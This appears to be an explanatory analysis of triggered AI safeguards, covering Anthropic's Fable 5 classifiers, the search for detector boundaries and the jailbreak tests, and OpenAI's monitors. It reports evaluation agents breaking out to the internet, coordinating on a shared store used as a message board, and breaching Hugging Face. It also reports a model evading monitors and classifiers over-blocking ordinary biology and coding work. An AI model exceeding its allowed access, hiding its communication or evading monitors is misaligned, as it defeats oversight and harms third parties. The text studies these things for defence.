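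Someone who sees that a request was blocked can reword it until it gets through, so a visible detector also has to cover the rewordings, many of which resemble harmless questions. If adversaries can't find the boundary, the operator can draw it closely around the requests it wants to stop.

Critics objected that honest users couldn't find the boundary either. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) described training small models for a travel app. After a bad answer from Claude Fable, such a developer couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had taken effect. Ready also warned that the rule could affect more companies as ordinary software firms increasingly train their own models.

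Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, said that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for other subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that others argued hidden limits would interfere with independent testing and public-interest research.

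Anthropic apologised and reversed its decision the day after launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers, according to Fortune (2026). The restriction remained, partly for national security reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals.

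Hiding the trigger improves security, but only to a limited extent. An adversary can run code to see whether it works, so weakened answers still reveal something about the safeguard, though more slowly. Anthropic also asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, but users can't report a block that is hidden from them. Outsiders would also have had difficulty checking the promise of very few false alarms.

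A trigger that only logs requests leaves every answer unchanged, so an adversary learns nothing from it, and the operator still gets evidence about the account. But the first harmful answer gets through, so logging alone suits harms that build up over many requests better than harms a single answer can cause.

### Making a search slower and more expensive

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. In its launch post for Fable 5, it set the goal of making the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Meeting that goal depends on connecting attempts that look unremarkable on their own.

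Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some adversaries send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. Staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

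Counting alarms by account can miss a search spread across several accounts. Retaining conversations helps because similar requests can reveal that the accounts belong to one search, though the operator may still not notice. A fixed retention period also limits which attempts the operator can compare, although Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for longer.

The policy mainly affected businesses that had used Claude with no data retention, and many in regulated industries found it hard to accept. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. It would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

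Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff for review. This should work well against stolen login details, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It may work less well if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse.

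While the new system is being introduced, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and its successors without retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page as of November 2026. The real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but Anthropic has less stored material for connecting attempts.

To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge applies to blocks for biology, distillation and frontier model development, where false alarm rates are lowest, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Blocks for cybersecurity remain free at that stage. Restricting the charge this way limits how often harmless users pay for the classifier's mistakes, but it also exempts one of the subjects that adversaries most want help with.

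At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token prompt costs two cents, so 100,000 blocked attempts would cost $2,000, a small amount for a well-funded group. If each attempt were a long agent task using 200,000 tokens, the same number would cost $200,000.

Detectors slow a search more when they miss different requests than when they miss similar ones. Replacing a detector can also make bypasses found earlier less useful. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, found a way past an early version of Fable 5's safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. This is only one case, but it suggests regular updates can make an adversary repeat some of the work.

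An update aimed at a known bypass has a narrower effect. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles new variations. Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale to help decide which bypasses need the fastest response, based on how much each one adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

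Randomised responses are a more speculative countermeasure. Suppose an operator varies the threshold randomly, so that a borderline request passes half the time. A single result then reveals little about the boundary, and estimating the pass rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attempts, around 48 of which raise an alarm. But someone who repeats that request five times has a 97% chance of getting it through. The operator can avoid this by using randomness only to block additional requests, but this causes more false alarms.

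### What Fable 5's launch tests measured

Anthropic announced at launch that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the roughly 1,000 hours came from a public contest, in which participants made about 100,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler and less clearly harmful ones.

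A separate private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At the public contest's rate of one success in 50,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average, so this result adds little evidence.

Both contests restricted participants in ways that real adversaries might avoid. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. But in one respect the contests were harder on the safeguards than real use would be, because they tested the classifiers and the model's own refusals without the account enforcement meant to support them. Participants made about 100 attempts an hour, so if most attempts raised alarms, a five-alarm limit would have closed each account within minutes.

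The UK AI Security Institute made more progress in less time. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

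In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. It warns against comparing such times, because for Fable 5 it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single questions. The institute's testers succeeded on single questions within hours because they could adapt their approach. A perfect score against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand people searching for its boundary.

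Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. If so, the operator has only days to notice a skilled search and stop it. Retraining the classifier may take too long. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 with an improved classifier 19 days after suspending it, though it spent some of that time in talks with the government. Closing the accounts involved would be much faster.

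SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a jailbreak almost immediately after Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic denied it was real. By September, the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of the successor model, Fable 5.1, at critical severity, the top level of Anthropic's draft scale.

### Do always-on layers resist search better?

An always-on layer has no detection threshold for an adversary to find, but it still fails on some requests, and an adversary can search for those. If the layer is 90% effective and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 41% in five attempts and nearly 100% in 100. The odds are the same against a detector with a 90% hit rate, but an always-on layer raises no alarm that could interrupt the search.

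Safety training also has a boundary, which a model reveals by refusing some requests and answering others. Training can still make a search harder within one conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, refused the later requests because of what the user had assembled through the earlier ones. An operator that retains traffic can also connect requests across a user's conversations, which a model can't do if it sees only the current one.

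The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic's automated red-teamer, an AI agent that tries to get a model to complete short cybersecurity tasks. The agent has up to 400 turns and can rewind after a block. It completed most of the tasks on Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. With standard safeguards in place, it completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8. It completed 5% on Fable 5.

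These results suggest that strict triggers can add a lot of resistance beyond what training provides. But the comparison between the two designs isn't fair, because the models differ and some of the tasks are simple ones with legitimate uses. Opus 4.6 may be trained to allow such tasks, while Fable 5 blocks them as part of its safety margin. Some of the added resistance therefore comes from refusing more kinds of work.

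A fair test would give equally skilled searchers the same model and the same amount of time, first with only an always-on layer and then with only a triggered one. Both layers would burden harmless users equally, and the test would include account closures, because an alarm's main advantage is that it can stop the search. None of Fable 5's launch tests did this, so the best evidence on search shows how long the classifiers last when nobody closes the account.

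## What happened when AI companies deployed triggered safeguards?

In 2026, Anthropic checked every request to Claude Fable 5 and set its trigger so cautiously that some basic medical questions went to a weaker model. It then spent months narrowing the range of requests the trigger acts on. OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its monitors scored well in tests, but it did not run them on the internal evaluations in which its models broke into another company's systems. It later began running the monitors more widely.

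### What sets off Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. The coverage of those language model tasks has been visible since the June reversal.

The classifiers check every request and everything the model reads to answer it, which Anthropic says includes files, web search results, memory and material from connected services. A user can therefore set off the safeguards with text they never typed. If someone asks for a summary of a folder that contains a virology paper, the classifiers may fire even though the request doesn't mention biology. Checking less of this material would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also let users hide a dangerous request in an attachment.

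In Anthropic's own apps, the system then sends the blocked request to an Opus model. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the reply. By autumn, biology and chemistry requests went to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still went to Opus 4.8, the original fallback. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Anthropic has also set up Opus 5 to pass some requests to Opus 4.8, including those for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

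The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. A language model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies, so the text that caused the block can trigger the classifiers again. Anthropic warns that returning to Fable 5 may cause another switch for this reason, and suggests editing the earlier message first. A false alarm early in a long conversation can therefore leave the user without the stronger model for the rest of it.

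Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. By default, they receive a reason for the block but no answer, so a false alarm disrupts them more than it does users who keep automatic switching on.

### Why "under 5% of sessions" is hard to interpret

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its Constitutional Classifiers++ system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per session and the second is per request. A session counts once however many requests it contains, and longer sessions are more likely to be flagged.

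The table gives the per-request rate that would affect 5% of sessions, assuming that flags are independent.

| Requests in each session | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

If each session had 100 requests, Fable 5's classifiers would fire about as often as the older system. The launch post doesn't define a session or give an average length, so outsiders can't convert between per-session and per-request rates.

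Fallback makes the counting even harder. If the third request in a ten-request conversation sets off the classifiers and the user stays on Opus for the rest, Opus answers eight requests even though the classifiers flagged only one.

The 5% figure also includes requests that Anthropic intends to block, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It is an average over all users, so somebody building websites might never see a fallback, while at launch a biologist would have seen one in nearly every working session.

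### Complaints about harmless requests

Users soon reported that the safeguards blocked harmless questions. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) described basic questions about cancer that switched the conversation to the weaker model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work.

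Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that typing "hello!" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, led to a fallback at the start of nearly every session, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The greeting itself was almost certainly not the cause. The classifiers check all of the model's input, so files or saved notes about disease may have triggered them, but this is a guess.

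Interconnects said the biology and cybersecurity filters seemed "quite sensitive" but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. But Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic had accepted these false alarms in exchange for an earlier release. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology. That is a reasonable trade if users lose little in a fallback, and outside benchmarks give some idea of how much they lose.

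### Which model took the test?

Independent testers struggled to tell which model had answered their questions. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that they also disagreed about what to measure. Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers, which made up about 8% of its tasks, in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores with Opus's answers and another that counted every block as a failure. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

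In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond with Opus's answers included and 55.56% without them. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Excluding Opus's answers lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an overall average can almost completely hide the effect on scientists.

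The GPQA result is also the best evidence for using a fallback instead of a refusal, because most of the blocked questions still got a correct answer.

The results on longer tasks are less clear. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus, though the diverted tasks may have been harder. The testers reported that the safeguards diverted 35% of tasks, which implies a combined pass rate of about 21.0%, but they reported 22.0%.

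Anthropic's own scores have the same ambiguity. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the successor model in September, reports that Opus completed most of the benchmark tasks on which the safeguards intervened. On one computer-use test, those tasks were given a score of zero instead. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so each score applies only to the model and classifiers as they were on the day of the test.

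### How the rules changed by autumn

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report also blocked more ordinary coding, so the blocks became broader before they narrowed. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block everything |
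| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a "large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic intended its classifier to block some harmless work, such as authorised penetration testing. It can therefore reduce the burden on harmless users either by making the classifier more accurate or by changing which work it permits, and its published improvements combine the two.

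In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail. It consulted experts, retrained the classifier, and found that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get help with laboratory results and symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

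Anthropic's September post gives the same 85% figure, but only for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The fall in all biology fallbacks may differ.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The figure can't be used to update the launch rate either, because it measures the average number of interventions per session rather than the share of sessions affected. If one session in 20 had ten interventions and the others had none, cutting the ten to four would lower the average by 60%, but 5% of sessions would still be affected.

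Anthropic is also opening programmes that give vetted security and life-science professionals looser safeguards. A classifier that reads only text can't tell an authorised tester from a criminal who sends the same request, so checking who the user is may help more than training the classifier further.

### OpenAI's monitors before July 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI applied GPT-5's topic classifier and reasoning monitor for biology to a later model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, similar to Anthropic's probe, that detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks.

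While those safeguards look for dangerous users, OpenAI used a separate monitor to look for misbehaviour by its own coding agents. The monitor read transcripts after the fact and rated each one's severity from 0 to 4, and staff mainly reviewed those rated 3 or 4.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated trials on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69% of trials. OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. Under the review process of the time, staff would probably not have seen most of these cases, even though the monitor had detected a problem. OpenAI was already developing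 further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

### The evaluations that the monitors did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws. It had switched off the production classifiers that block such work to measure what the models could do without them. It also left out the production system prompts and "auto-review", in which another model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI monitored model reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these evaluations.

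According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI's gap in coverage was far worse than leaving a random sample of activity unmonitored, because the models it left out were capable, had instructions to exploit software, and had few other safeguards. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of activity, but 60% of the dangerous activity happens in the remaining 5%. Even if the monitor caught 97.6% of the dangerous activity it covered, it would catch only 39% of the total. Anthropic's cyber incidents revealed a similar gap.

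Wider coverage alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also failed to act on an alarm it did receive. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff let the run continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. After the store crashed, another alarm on 5 July led OpenAI to take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents found a new way out the next day.

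A triggered layer that relies on people is only as effective as their decisions. On 27 June, the intervention didn't stop anything, even though the hit rate was perfect.

### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, but the evidence for this varies in strength.

The production classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This was almost guaranteed, because the evaluation requires the kind of work the classifiers are designed to block. Leaving them on would have prevented the break-in, but it would also have blocked the work the evaluation was meant to measure.

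OpenAI then ran new tests with the production system prompt and surrounding software. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack other infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The system prompt is an always-on layer, so these tests suggest the missing always-on safeguards mattered as much as the missing triggers. Auto-review, a triggered layer, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

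The claim about monitoring is more useful, because a monitor can watch an evaluation without blocking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor's hit rate on this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. A detector usually looks better on an event that helped shape it, and the GPT-5.5 tests showed how far ratings can fall on unfamiliar behaviour.

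METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated what the agents did, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). So far, only OpenAI has claimed that the safeguards would have worked.

OpenAI has since kept monitoring in place during such a test by running the safeguards in observation-only mode. It gave Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment.

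### What can happen in 30 minutes?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new monitoring system that August. It works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
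3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
4. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference compute, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's latest cascade. But Anthropic's cascade judges one exchange at a time, while OpenAI's investigators may have to read the history of a long task.

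The two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, and the Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much agents can do in that time. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The Decoder says they took place over two and a half days, while Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a campaign of about four and a half days. That is an average of 160 to 290 actions an hour, and probably many more in bursts.

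In a slow campaign like this one, stopping the agents after an hour would have prevented 98% or 99% of those actions if they had worked at a steady pace. OpenAI took about eight days from the first intrusion to notice anything.

An hour is still too long for harm that takes only one step. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message board. Pausing that agent an hour later would not have stopped other agents from using them. The hour also starts only when the monitor surfaces a concern, so it doesn't include the time taken to recognise the problem. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if staff don't respond, and ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

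The response is already faster when customers use Astra, because the monitor automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity, though it also stops some legitimate work.

It may also become harder to know how much the monitor misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than Sol did and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour probably explains part of this. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags, so the flag count alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

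### How the deployments compare

The last column covers OpenAI's internal monitoring and the similar system it runs for Astra's customers.

| | Fable 5's classifiers | OpenAI's 2025 biology monitor | OpenAI's staged monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Every request and everything the model reads | All traffic to the protected model | Every token in the runs it covers |
| Response | Fallback to Opus, or a refusal in the API by default | Withholds the reply or cuts it off | Internally, staff may pause the run; for customers, the system pauses or stops the task |
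| Delay before acting | Acts before or during the reply | Acts before or during the reply | Up to about an hour internally after a concern surfaces; automatic for customers |
| What users see | A notice and a label, or a reason code in the API | No reply, or a partial one | A request to review the action in ChatGPT and Codex; a stopped task in the API |
| Published error rates | Flagged 407 of 410 cybersecurity test runs | Hit rates of 96.0% for the classifier and 83.8% for the monitor | None in the August announcement |

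Anthropic's announcements give reductions of 85% and 60% but not the starting rates. The August post on biology gives no hit rate or false alarm rate for the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower trigger also misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic checked that it still generally fires on those requests, but that could be true even if protection is much weaker than before.

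OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give a hit rate, a false alarm rate or the share of activity that each stage escalates. The GPT-5.5 hit rates are for an earlier monitor with a different design. OpenAI has published a target for how soon an alert should follow a concern, but not how long its monitor takes to recognise a concern. Agents working at the pace of the July incident would take a few more actions during each minute of that delay.
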